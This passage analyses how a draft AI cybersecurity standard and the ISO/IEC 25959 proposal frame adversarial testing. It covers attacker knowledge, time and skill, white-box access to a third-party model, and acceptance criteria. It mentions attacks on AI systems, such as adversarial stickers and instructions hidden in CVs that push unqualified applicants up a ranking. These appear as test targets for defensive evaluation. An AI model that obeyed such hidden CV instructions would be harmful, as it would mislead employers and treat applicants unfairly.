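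The part on adversarial testing has a heading for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, but none of the clause's headings mentions the attacker's time, skill or equipment, all of which ENISA scores for smartcards. Knowledge alone doesn't define a test, because an attacker with full knowledge but only an hour may achieve less than one who starts with none and has a month. The final standard should have providers state all four.

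The proposal for ISO/IEC 25959 is more specific about the attacker's knowledge, which it ties to the product's risk. As BSI describes it, a laboratory would assume black-box attackers for a low-risk personal product. For an automated checkout, it would concentrate on attacks that work in the physical world, such as a sticker that makes an expensive item register as a cheap one. For a self-driving car, it would assume white-box attackers with full knowledge of the system.

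White-box testing would be difficult for the recruitment company if it can access its language model only through another company's service. It could give testers its own code, instructions and fine-tuning data, but not the model's parameters. The model's developer would have to run that part of the test or give the testers access. The two companies could settle this in the written agreement that the amended AI Act requires.

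The heading for acceptance criteria shares a page with two other kinds of testing and the start of the next clause. That leaves little room for a separate threshold for each attack, so providers will probably have to set many thresholds themselves. The draft's scope nevertheless includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Criteria can differ between providers and still be objective, as long as two assessors who read the same records would reach the same verdict.

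For attacks hidden in CVs, the recruitment company might decide before testing starts that the software passes only if three testers who know its defences spend 80 hours each and none gets an unqualified applicant into the top ten. An assessor could easily check whether the software passed. Whether 80 hours was enough would still be a matter of judgement, and the company should have to give its reasons. The draft states that it does not "provide guarantees against all possible attacks", so a pass would not mean that the software resists every attack, which the sceptic says no test can show.
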